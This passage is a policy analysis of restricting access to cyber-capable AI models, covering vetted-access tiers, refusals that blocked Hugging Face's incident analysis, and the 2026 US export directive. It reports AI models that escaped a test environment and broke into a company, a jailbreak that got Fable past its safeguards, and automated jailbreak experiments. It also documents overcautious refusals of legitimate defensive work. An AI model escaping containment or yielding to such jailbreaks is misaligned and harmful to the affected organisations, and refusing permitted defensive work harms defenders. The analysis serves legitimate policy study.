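This weakness is probably worse for finding flaws than for exploiting them, because a request to look for mistakes in code resembles normal work, while a request for a working exploit is easier to recognise. The strongest models also seem to have their largest advantage over open ones in building exploits, so providers are probably best at blocking the step for which an attacker most needs their model. Blocking exploit requests also hinders defenders, who need exploits to prove that a flaw is real and that a fix works.

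### Who gets access

Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing for the importance of the software they maintain. About 150 organisations joined the first 50 in June and had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). They added industries the first group had barely covered, including power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimates that, for most members, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. The new members come from countries friendly to the United States, including France, India, Japan and South Korea, according to press reports quoted in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*.

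That gave Glasswing about 200 members. In the same announcement, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber capabilities. Even if that means only 200,000, Glasswing had reached about one in a thousand. This ratio somewhat understates the project's benefit, because a fix to a major browser or operating system protects everyone who installs it. But a hospital also depends on its own configuration and its own old software, which no Glasswing member will examine for it.

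Anthropic did not open Mythos-level capability to everyone because it lacked safeguards that were both strong and precise enough, and knew of no other developer that had them. Fable 5's switch to a weaker model, introduced a week later, was a way around this problem. Anthropic's three tiers of vetted access followed in October.

OpenAI has relied more on having users apply for access. Its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the three levels of its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, as of May. Everyone could use GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards. Verified defenders got fewer refusals on work such as analysing malware, but OpenAI still blocked requests to steal credentials or attack other people's systems. A smaller group responsible for critical infrastructure got a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained mainly to be more permissive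 and did not intend to be much more capable.

In August, OpenAI reorganised this access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue for most defensive work and Daybreak Red for authorised attacks on a customer's own systems and for research into vulnerabilities. The table summarises the rules OpenAI had published by the end of November. In the table, "Fewer refusals" applies only when the customer has switched Daybreak on for the request.

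| Model | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
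| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

A defender with only Blue therefore has to choose between a newer model and an older one that refuses less. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that Astra with Daybreak Blue refused every task on RemoteExploitBench, a test of offensive work, while GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of them. Some of that strictness may be temporary. OpenAI said in an earlier version of its rules that it was working to reduce Astra's refusals for Blue customers, and it has since allowed this for those whose organisation also holds Red.

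OpenAI has tightened its rules for individuals. In August it described both tiers as open to approved individuals. By late November only businesses and other organisations could apply for Red, although some individuals kept access as an exception. Someone like Provos, who found an 18-year-old flaw with his own harness, could now apply only for Blue unless he applied through an organisation.

GPT-6 Cyber has the strictest conditions. OpenAI rates it Critical, the top level of cyber risk in its own framework, and has so far offered it only to selected Red customers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). Customers can connect their own software to it only from network addresses they registered in advance. It costs $20 per million tokens read and $100 per million written, according to C5N's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6 Cyber, una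 inteligencia artificial capaz de hallar fallas críticas*. At those prices, an investigation of 10 million tokens, about what Provos needed with Anthropic's models, would cost between $200 and $1,000. A large company can easily afford that, but a volunteer maintainer with hundreds of suspected flaws to check may not be able to.

An organisation that has not been approved to use a model can hire a company that has. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (August 2026) lists 16 such partners, including Accenture, IBM, Cisco and Cloudflare. Only the partner has access to the model, and the customer receives the partner's work. This should reach many more organisations than direct approval could, but the customer must pay and depend on a second company.

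OpenAI says "thousands" of security professionals take part in Daybreak, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). Glasswing's total is a number of organisations, some of which employ thousands of security staff, so readers can't tell from the two totals which company has admitted more defenders.

### The refusals at Hugging Face

In July 2026, an AI agent system broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and left a record of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face wanted to use AI models to analyze this record and work out what the intruder had touched. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company first tried leading commercial models. The analysis required sending them large numbers of real attack commands, and the providers blocked these requests because the safeguards could not tell a defender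 from an attacker. CBS News names Claude Opus and Fable among the models that blocked the requests.

Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that it says would usually take days. It did not report how much time it lost on the first attempt. Because GLM-5.2 worked, the refusals probably caused some delay but did little to change the outcome. A company without the hardware or staff to run a large model would have been worse off. Running the model in-house also kept the attacker's data and the credentials it referenced inside the company, which would have been a good reason to do so even if the commercial models had completed the analysis.

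At first nobody outside OpenAI knew what the attacker was, and many people took the case as proof that attackers with unrestricted models now faced defenders with restricted ones. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, said that the safeguards had impaired defence and were making American companies less competitive (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI (2026) announced that the attacker was a combination of its own models. The company had been testing their hacking ability with reduced refusals and without its usual classifiers, and they had escaped from the test environment.

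The case is good evidence that safeguards can obstruct a defender. It is not evidence that outsiders can assemble an equally capable attacker from open components, because this attacker included one of OpenAI's most advanced models, with its safeguards deliberately reduced. The case also shows a limit of access restriction. Account checks would not have helped, because the provider's own researchers were running the models.

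Vetted access might have prevented the refusals, at least from OpenAI's models. Trusted Access for Cyber already covered malware analysis in May, and OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to it after the attack. We don't know whether the models would have accepted thousands of live attack commands even with that access. A company also can't wait for approval in the middle of a break-in. Hugging Face therefore advises others to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack.

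The company added that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. But its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said in a post quoted by CNA that defenders everywhere need more powerful models "without restrictions".

Defenders other than Hugging Face have also run into refusals. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many were getting high refusal rates from leading models, but gives no rate for ordinary defensive work. Refusals can obstruct evaluators too. SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk, found that one model's refusals prevented a benchmark from being completed. This matters for policy because a refusal does not show whether the model could have done the task. A tester who counted refusals as failures would give Astra zero on RemoteExploitBench and badly underestimate what someone could do with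 the model without its safeguards.

### Is gating worth the cost?

Jaya Baloo, AISLE's chief operating officer and security chief, puts the case for gating well in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, although she thinks it fails in practice. The argument is that a capable model gives anyone who uses it years of expertise. Elite state hackers already have that expertise, so the worry is everyone else. Restricting access won't stop a determined adversary, but it can slow the spread of the capability, raise costs and gain time.

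Hosting a model also lets the provider learn from misuse. According to CBS News, Anthropic recently found people using Claude in ways that could have supported the development of biological weapons. It banned the accounts, reported them and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. If those people had run an open-weight model on their own machines, probably nobody would have noticed. This seems to me the best argument for gating, because it holds even if the safeguards miss some misuse at first.

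The other main benefit is that defenders get a head start. Glasswing's members reported more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks, and once a flaw is fixed, attackers can't use it on an updated machine. But Anthropic expected the head start to be short. In June it estimated that many other companies would have models of the same class within six to twelve months, and that they might release them without safeguards against misuse.

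Baloo mainly objects that attack and defence draw on the same skills. A team can't judge how serious a flaw is without understanding how someone would attack it, so a rule against offensive help also removes defensive help. She believes that restrictions hurt security teams much more than they hinder attackers, though she doesn't measure either effect. She expects small companies and public bodies to lose the most. A town council might have used the best model to make up for a lack of specialists, whereas a bank that can't get the model can hire more of them.

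She also compares gating to the American export controls on encryption in the 1990s, which she says mainly delayed defenders. The international controls on intrusion software that governments agreed in 2013 are a closer parallel. Happe and colleagues report that critics found these rules hindered routine research, such as sharing vulnerabilities across borders, and that the United States declined to implement them as originally written. These are reasonable warnings about badly written rules. However, nobody could withdraw a copy of an encryption program once it was abroad, whereas a provider can close an account on a hosted model at any time. The history is therefore better evidence of how gating can hinder defenders than of whether it can work.

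Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and visiting researcher at King's College London, told CNA that restricting legitimate defenders while attackers can still get capable models creates an "asymmetric disadvantage". He expects it to grow as open models improve. According to The Vanguard USA, some researchers also say that Daybreak Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

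How serious this is depends on the restriction gap, because a defender without access loses as much capability as an attacker with the same harness. If the gap is small, gating achieves little, but it should also do defenders little harm, because they can download the same open models as attackers, as Hugging Face did. In that case, Olejnik's asymmetry appears only where defenders can't use those models. Baloo's account suggests this will be common, because defenders are short of time, people and tools, while budgets and purchasing rules rarely hold attackers back. For example, a hospital with two IT staff could not realistically set up GLM-5.2 on its own servers during a break-in.

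If gated models are much more capable than open ones, gating keeps a valuable tool from attackers, but also from every defender outside the access programme. Its merits then depend mostly on who has access.

Nearly everyone in this debate has a commercial interest in it. Baloo's company competes with Anthropic in finding and fixing flaws. Delangue's business depends on open models, and the share price of Zhipu, which developed GLM-5.2, rose nearly ninefold between January and the Hugging Face episode. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter in July urging policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models, and several of them sell the chips or computing power that these models run on.

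On the other side, OpenAI and Anthropic sell security products built on the models they restrict, and a customer who can't get the same capability elsewhere will pay more for it. RTTNews' *Anthropic Boosts Project Glasswing To 150 Organizations In 15 Countries* (2026) notes that Anthropic had recently filed confidentially to go public when it expanded Glasswing. These interests don't make the companies' arguments wrong, but they are a reason to give more weight to what each company says against its own interest, such as OpenAI's admission that its safeguards block legitimate work and Hugging Face's statement that hosted models should still have safeguards.

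### Allocating access better

Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, told CNA that providers should keep their safety measures but rethink who gets access. He wanted them to replace a single refusal policy for everybody with what he called "controlled capability allocation". Less than three weeks later, OpenAI announced its two Daybreak tiers, which roughly match that approach.

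I think this reply is largely right, because most of the complaints are about who gets access and how quickly. Approving incident responders in advance would have helped in a case like Hugging Face's. Providers could answer part of Baloo's objection about inequality by giving independent researchers a way to qualify for the stronger tiers, offering cheap access to the maintainers of small but widely used projects, and admitting defenders from countries that are not American allies.

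Giving more organisations access makes leaks more likely. Suppose, with an invented figure, that each organisation independently has a one in 10,000 chance per year of letting an attacker gain its access. With 200 organisations, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 2%. With 200,000, it is close to certain. At that scale vetting can't keep the capability from every attacker, so the provider has to rely on monitoring and bans to limit what someone can do with a stolen account.

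Better allocation would also leave defenders dependent on a few firms. Under OpenAI's rules, even a contract does not guarantee access to Daybreak, and in June customers lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for more than two weeks because of a government order. Baloo advises security chiefs to treat their AI providers as a supply risk and to assume that their adversaries also have capable models. For many organisations, the obvious fallback is to run an open-weight model on their own machines, as Hugging Face did. That works only as long as somebody keeps releasing good open-weight models, which attackers can download too.

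## Government licensing and the suspension of June 2026

A government can overrule a provider's decision about who may use its model. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) calls this the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models. Earlier controls had mostly dealt with chips and computing power. Commerce withdrew the requirement after 18 days, but it is still unclear whether the requirement was legal or how dangerous the finding that prompted it was.

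### From the directive to its withdrawal

An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary government review of powerful models before release. Anthropic took part and gave officials an early look at the new model. It also says the US government, AISI and other testers spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable's safeguards. A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. None of the testers found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of forbidden help. Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June.

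Commerce's letter arrived at 5:21 that Friday afternoon. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter barred access to the models by every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone that night. Bloomberg Government reported in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) that a US official confirmed Commerce had sent the letter.

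The letter did not explain the danger. Anthropic understood that someone had shown the government a jailbreak of Fable. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the jailbreak to a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner. The researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

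The reported jailbreak concerned Fable, but the order also covered Mythos, so Mythos's vetted users lost access because of a suspected weakness in safeguards designed for the general public. Commerce partly corrected this on 26 June, when it let Anthropic restore Mythos to some American organisations, which MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* describes as operators and defenders of critical infrastructure.

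Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of Commerce that tests AI models, examined the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". A published test report would be better evidence than Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view. But if the summary is right, Fable was already well protected on 12 June, and the new classifier can't have reduced the risk much.

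Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. In a letter that Mint's *'We'll begin restoring access tomorrow'* quotes from Reuters, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick listed three things that Anthropic had agreed to do:

- detect and address security risks from the models proactively
- work with the government on protocols, standards and releases, for future models as well as these two
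- tell the government about malicious activity

The second commitment may matter most in the long run, because it gives officials a role in releases that the June order did not cover. Anthropic also promised them earlier access to its most capable models, staff to help with testing, and computing power.

The settlement also inconvenienced users, since Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Blocked requests go to Claude Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's own tests, that model could find the same flaws, so the block does little to hinder an attacker looking for those particular flaws unless Opus 4.8's safeguards stop the request.

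OpenAI came under similar pressure. It delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and gave the model to a small group of vetted partners, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers".

The secrecy of the order encouraged speculation about its motive. In January, the Defense Department had cancelled a $200 million contract with Anthropic after the company refused to let the department use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department then labelled the company a supply chain risk. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* reports that some observers suspected the government of singling Anthropic out, and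 argues that Commerce could have ended the speculation by publishing its reasons. Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a statute to set out a transparent process. The European Union has written such a power into its AI Act.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

Exporting something usually means sending or taking it out of the country. American law also recognises a *deemed export*, the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. If an engineer in California gives a Brazilian colleague a controlled chip design, the law can treat this as an export to Brazil, even though the design never left the building. The Commerce Department administers these rules, the Export Administration Regulations, under a 2018 statute.

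Commerce imposed the June requirement through an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. Commerce has often sent such letters to chip companies about particular customers in China. According to Just Security, this letter was unprecedented in its breadth, because it covered all foreigners everywhere.

The legal basis looks weak in places. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the text, which Bloomberg published on 16 June. Commerce relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence uses in specific countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But Commerce applied the requirement to people from every country and did not say which military-intelligence uses the models would serve. It also cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, which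 seems a better fit.

The larger difficulty is whether a user of a hosted model receives any technology. When a French programmer in Boston asks Fable to check some code, a server sends back an answer, and the programmer never sees the model's parameters, architecture or source code. According to Harvard Law Review, Commerce said in 2016 that "potential access" to technology is not a release, and it has classed cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) likewise finds that Commerce had consistently held that remote use of cloud software is not an export unless technology or source code changes hands.

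The government could reply that a user can extract the technology through distillation (training another model on the answers). Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review compares this to ordinary software, where a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct source code from the version of a program that a computer runs, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover that version. This is a good argument against treating every user as a recipient of the model. It is weaker for an account that sends millions of systematic queries, but the order did not distinguish such accounts from other users.

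Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the government's authority plausible, though he calls the facts murky. He has also suggested that the exported technology may be a model's individual answers, if they contain information needed to develop something the regulations already control. A working exploit sent to a foreign customer might qualify, but help with a tax return would not. This theory poses a difficulty for Commerce, which placed the requirement on the models and did not say which controlled items their answers would help to develop.

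Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* makes a broader version of the government's case. It argues that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. That describes their purpose fairly, but it doesn't show that the current definition of a release covers a chat with a model.

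The government probably has a stronger case for applying the order to Anthropic's own foreign employees. A few of them may work directly with the parameters, and giving them the parameters probably does count as releasing technology. The order was hardest to defend as applied to the hundreds of millions of customers it affected most.

One company sued on 23 June, arguing that using a hosted model is not a release. Commerce lifted the order a week later, so a court may not rule on that argument until Commerce issues another order.

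It is also unclear who would have to check users' nationality under a lasting licence system. Tech Policy Press reports that many developers want the duty to fall mainly on users and downstream access, because the models never leave the country. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises developers and their customers to consider internal controls on users' nationality. With such checks, Anthropic could have kept serving Americans in June.

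However, nationality is a crude way to sort attackers from defenders. The check would have let an American criminal through but blocked AISI's British staff, who had helped to test Fable's safeguards.

### Published code and open weights

Software that its makers have published generally falls outside the export regulations. Harvard Law Review suggests that this exception might have protected Fable, because so many people could use it. That seems doubtful, because Anthropic made Fable widely available to use but kept the software itself private. It would also be awkward to argue both that customers never receive the model and that the public already has it.

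Open-weight models fit the exception much better. In January 2025, the Biden administration created a control category for the parameters of certain closed models but excluded models with published parameters, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, so Commerce had no existing list entry for Fable in June 2026, which may be why it used a private letter.

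Washington briefly required a licence for a model that its provider could monitor and switch off, but not for models that nobody could switch off. According to Lawfare, Z.AI released GLM-5.2 the day after the shutdown and marketed it on borderless access. Training such a model takes longer than a day, so the order can't have led Z.AI to build it. But the order gave foreign companies a good reason to want a model that Washington could not take away.

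*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work once a model's weights are public, but "only at the right chokepoints". The June order had a good chokepoint because every request to Fable had to pass through servers controlled by Anthropic or its cloud partners, so one letter could stop its use worldwide in an evening. A published model has no equivalent. A state can act before publication or try to control the hardware needed to run large models, but a licence rule for the published files would mostly bind people who were willing to obey it. Another essay at Just Security similarly concludes that such controls would be porous and would disrupt innovation.

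The following month, the US and Chinese governments nevertheless both signalled that they might restrict open-weight models, as Uren (2026) reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*. China later drafted its own export rules.

### Encryption and intrusion software

Governments have tried to control the spread of software before. In 1991, the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon reached other countries. American law at the time classed strong encryption as a munition, and federal investigators spent about three years considering whether Zimmermann had exported it illegally. They dropped the case in 1996. By then, MIT Press had printed the program's source code as a book, because the export rules did not cover printed books.

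In 1999, a federal appeals court ruled that the controls on encryption source code violated the right to free speech, but it later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case. The government largely freed published encryption code from licensing in 2000. Publication had made the rules useless against anyone who could download or type in a program, but companies still shipped weakened encryption to foreign customers because of them. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak versions, which attackers could exploit.

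The second precedent came from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 states that agree on lists of sensitive goods and software and then write them into their own laws. In 2013, the states added systems for creating, delivering and operating intrusion software to the lists. They were mainly concerned about companies that sold spyware to repressive governments.

Wassenaar's lists exclude software in the public domain, so the new rule did not cover free hacking tools that anyone could download. It applied to commercial products and, critics said, to routine research. The members responded in 2017 by exempting vulnerability disclosure and incident response. The United States introduced the controls only in 2021, with a further exception for many exports of security tools.

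Publication therefore made the encryption rules ineffective, while the drafters of the intrusion-software rules accepted from the start that they could not control published code. An open-weight model is much like PGP in that it is hard to control once published, whereas the provider of a hosted model can still restrict access to it.

The encryption analogy fails in two other ways. First, encryption mainly protects its users, and governments objected because it also hid criminals and foreign states from them. A working exploit can do direct damage, so there is more to gain from delaying its spread. Second, even a short delay can be useful. Controls on encryption had to last indefinitely to preserve a government's ability to read messages, but a control on an AI model might need to last only until defenders have fixed the flaws the model can find. However, an order that also switches off the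 model for defenders wastes some of that time.

The Wassenaar experience is more useful for deciding how to write such a rule. The Wassenaar members eventually exempted vulnerability disclosure and incident response, regardless of where the people doing this work came from. The June directive had no such exemption, which could have let partners who were using Mythos to fix software continue.

### What the jailbreak showed

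The government had evidence that Fable's safeguards had failed in a particular case. To judge the danger, it also needed to know what an attacker would gain. On 12 June, Anthropic said the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking the model to read a specific codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic had also seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities.

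Anthropic then gave the same work to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. All eight models it tried on the single exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Because Kimi K2.7 belongs to a line of open-weight models, the restriction gap for these flaws was apparently close to zero.

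This evidence is useful but limited. Anthropic ran the tests while trying to get its product back on the market, and it did not report how many attempts each model needed or how much help each received. The tests also covered only flaws that Fable had already found. Officials might reasonably have worried that a technique that worked on easy flaws would also work on hard ones.

Anthropic replies that it sets Fable's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that few dangerous ones get through, and it calls this a safety margin. A jailbreak can therefore get a harmless request past the classifiers without giving access to anything dangerous, and Anthropic believes Amazon's did only that. If so, the government was right that the safeguards had failed, but the failure could cause little harm, as Anthropic argues.

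Riegler and colleagues see the episode as close to a natural experiment for their view that capability belongs to a whole system. The finding concerned a model prompted in a particular way to do a particular task, but the government restricted the model itself. They also note that the two sides had no shared way to measure how much the jailbreak added to what public models could already do.

Another of their experiments shows that counting successful jailbreaks would not have settled the question. Five copies of a small open-weight model sent 225 attacks each to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, asking for instructions for explosives, a phishing email or help with breaking into a computer. Each of these two models judged whether attacks on the other had succeeded. One of the researchers then read every response marked as a success and counted only those with usable harmful content. Automated graders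 also scored the responses using a published rubric.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Success according to the other model | 60.9% | 40.0% |
| Harmful content confirmed by a researcher | 45.8% | 0% |
| Harmful according to two automated graders using the rubric | 42.7% and 44.0% | 11.6% and 4.9% |

GPT-4o often scored Claude's well-organised refusals as successful attacks. The error was much larger for one model than for the other, so a regulator could not correct for it by taking a fixed percentage off every score. The two models' attack success rates differed by about 21 percentage points when GPT-4o judged the responses, and by about 46 points when the researcher read them.

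The exact figures are less reliable than the difference between the measures. A single researcher checked each response once and kept no record of the individual decisions. The automated graders support the ranking, but they scored Claude above zero because they gave credit for partial compliance. Both models were out of date by the middle of 2026, and none of the three tasks involved finding flaws in code. The experiment is therefore evidence about how people measure jailbreaks, but not about how safe Fable was.

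### Scoring a jailbreak

Anthropic published a draft scale for this purpose shortly after Fable's return, which it had worked on with its Glasswing partners. Anthropic calls it Cyber Jailbreak Severity, or CJS. It runs from CJS-0, for findings that are merely informational, to CJS-4, for critical ones, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors add up scores on four criteria:

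- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or offensive tasks the same technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is rated CJS-0. According to Riegler and colleagues, the gain is zero when a public tool produces an equivalent result in a reasonable time, in an equivalent harness and without extra expert help.

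Suppose a researcher finds a prompt that makes Fable reveal the image flaw in the browser. If an assessor gives GLM-5.2 the same code in a comparable harness and it also finds the flaw, the capability gain is zero. The finding is then rated CJS-0, even if the prompt is widely available online and works on the first try.

If no public tool can find the flaw, capability gain is above zero and the assessor scores the other criteria. The technique works only on this flaw, so it scores zero for breadth. It needs a single prompt, so it scores high for ease of weaponisation. The researcher took months to discover it and has told only Anthropic, so it scores zero for discoverability. The sum of the scores gives a provisional level, which the assessor may raise but not lower. A new critical flaw in widely used software is one of the listed reasons for raising it, so this finding could end up well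 above its provisional level.

Mitchell (2026) describes Anthropic's examples from both ends of the scale in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4, and an attack example from common tutorials rates CJS-0.

If Anthropic's tests were sound, the June finding would also rate CJS-0. That rating would be somewhat convenient for Anthropic, since both the scale and the model are its own. But the principle behind the scale is sensible, because a jailbreak that gives attackers only what they can already get elsewhere is a poor reason to shut down a model.

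The principle is harder to apply, because the result depends on the harness that the assessor uses for comparison, as Galea Curmi and Wilde's tests showed. An assessor with a poor harness might conclude that no public model can find a flaw that a well-equipped attacker could find easily.

"Publicly available" is also broader than "open-weight". Anthropic compared Fable with GPT-5.5, a hosted model with its own safeguards and account bans. If another hosted model is the only alternative, an attacker may not be able to use it for the same purpose. Regulators could therefore score capability gain twice, once against all public models and once against those an attacker can run privately.

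The industry's second draft, the Frontier Model Forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework, uses four similar criteria, each scored from zero to three, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. Capability gain has the most weight, and a zero on it means that existing models or tools can already do what the jailbreak allows. The Forum stresses that even such a jailbreak may need fixing by ordinary means. It is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

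Under both schemes, a jailbreak's rating can become outdated even if the jailbroken model does not change. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw just before then would have helped attackers greatly, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. A new open-weight model can also lower a jailbreak's rating, so a jailbreak that justifies a suspension in June may no longer justify one in December.

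## How soon open-weight models catch up

Attackers don't need to jailbreak a restricted model once they can get the same help from one they can download for free, so the usefulness of a restriction depends heavily on how soon open-weight models catch up. Recent estimates of their lag in cyber capability mostly fall between four and seven months. The estimates differ partly because they cover different models and partly because testers measure the lag differently.

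### How testers measure a lag

Testers give the same tasks to an open-weight model and to closed models released at different times. They find the earliest closed model that did at least as well as the open one, then count the months between the two release dates. If s is a model's score and t its release date, the lag of an open model o behind the closed models c is:

lag(o) = t(o) − min{ t(c) : s(c) ≥ s(o) }

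On one set of tasks, GLM-5.2 from June 2026 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. Scores are rarely identical, so testers have to decide how close counts as equal.

Weak elicitation makes the lag look longer than it is. Suppose an open model scores 50% in the tester's harness but would score 60% in a better one. The tester will match it with an older closed model than the one it can actually equal, and an attacker who builds the better harness will have the capability sooner than estimated. This is a realistic worry, since an engineered prompt more than doubled GLM-5.1's yield in Galea Curmi and Wilde's tests. The lag looks shorter than it is if closed models refuse tasks they could do. CAISI, the American testing centre, avoided much of this problem in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by testing the closed models with their classifiers and similar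 outer safeguards switched off.

The lag also depends on the kind of task. A short task tests one skill, such as exploiting a flaw in a website, and testers can run dozens of them, so the average is fairly precise. A long simulated attack also tests whether the model can keep a plan going, and a single failure can end the attempt. Suppose a hypothetical attack has 32 steps, with one try at each. A model that succeeds at 98% of steps will finish 52% of attacks, while one that succeeds at 95% will finish 19%. The two would look almost equal on short tasks. Real agents can retry a step, which reduces the effect, but it is still a good reason to expect longer lags on long attacks.

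### AISI's tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro

AISI used both kinds of test in its July analysis. The 70 short tasks ranged from 18 that someone with a technical background could usually solve to 8 that would require more than ten years' security experience. Each model got five attempts per task. The long test was the 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, and AISI averaged each model's results over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each.

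| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Closed models with similar results on short tasks | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | Opus 4.5 |
| Lag on short tasks | 4 months | 5 months |
| Result on the simulated network | As far as Opus 4.5 | Less far than Sonnet 4.5 |
| Lag on the simulated network | Just under 7 months | At least 7 months |
| Cost per short task, open against closed | $6.12 against $15.17 | $0.28 against $12.50 |
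| Cost per network run, open against closed | $46 against $85 | $1.19 against $85 |

AISI summarises the results as a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025. The newer range fits GLM-5.2 well but understates DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag. On the network, V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best closed models at cyber work. The drop since 2025 is also uncertain, because the two ranges overlap and the newer one comes from only two models.

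GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 through the first 11 steps of the network attack and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or failed to sustain a long plan. An attacker might be able to fix a planning problem with a harness that has good memory and checks, but probably not a lack of skill.

The cost figures for short tasks cover only tasks that both models solved every time. On harder tasks, an attacker would also pay for failed attempts. DeepSeek's $1.19 run also got less far through the network than the $85 run. AISI calculated these costs from advertised prices and ran the open models through other providers, so real costs may differ. Still, with a forty-fold difference in price, an attacker could pay for many failed attempts with an open model and spend less overall.

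CAISI used a different set of tests and also estimated a lag of four months for GLM-5.2, because the model scored level with Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks. CAISI estimated the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together, on a scale where a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If the stronger model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points below it will solve the task about 9% of the time.

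Across all subjects, however, CAISI put GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, a lag of six months. Z.ai may have concentrated on coding and security. It had claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's private software test. Developers can train towards public tests, deliberately or not, so these tests probably understate the lag somewhat.

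### GLM-5.3 and the jump of April 2026

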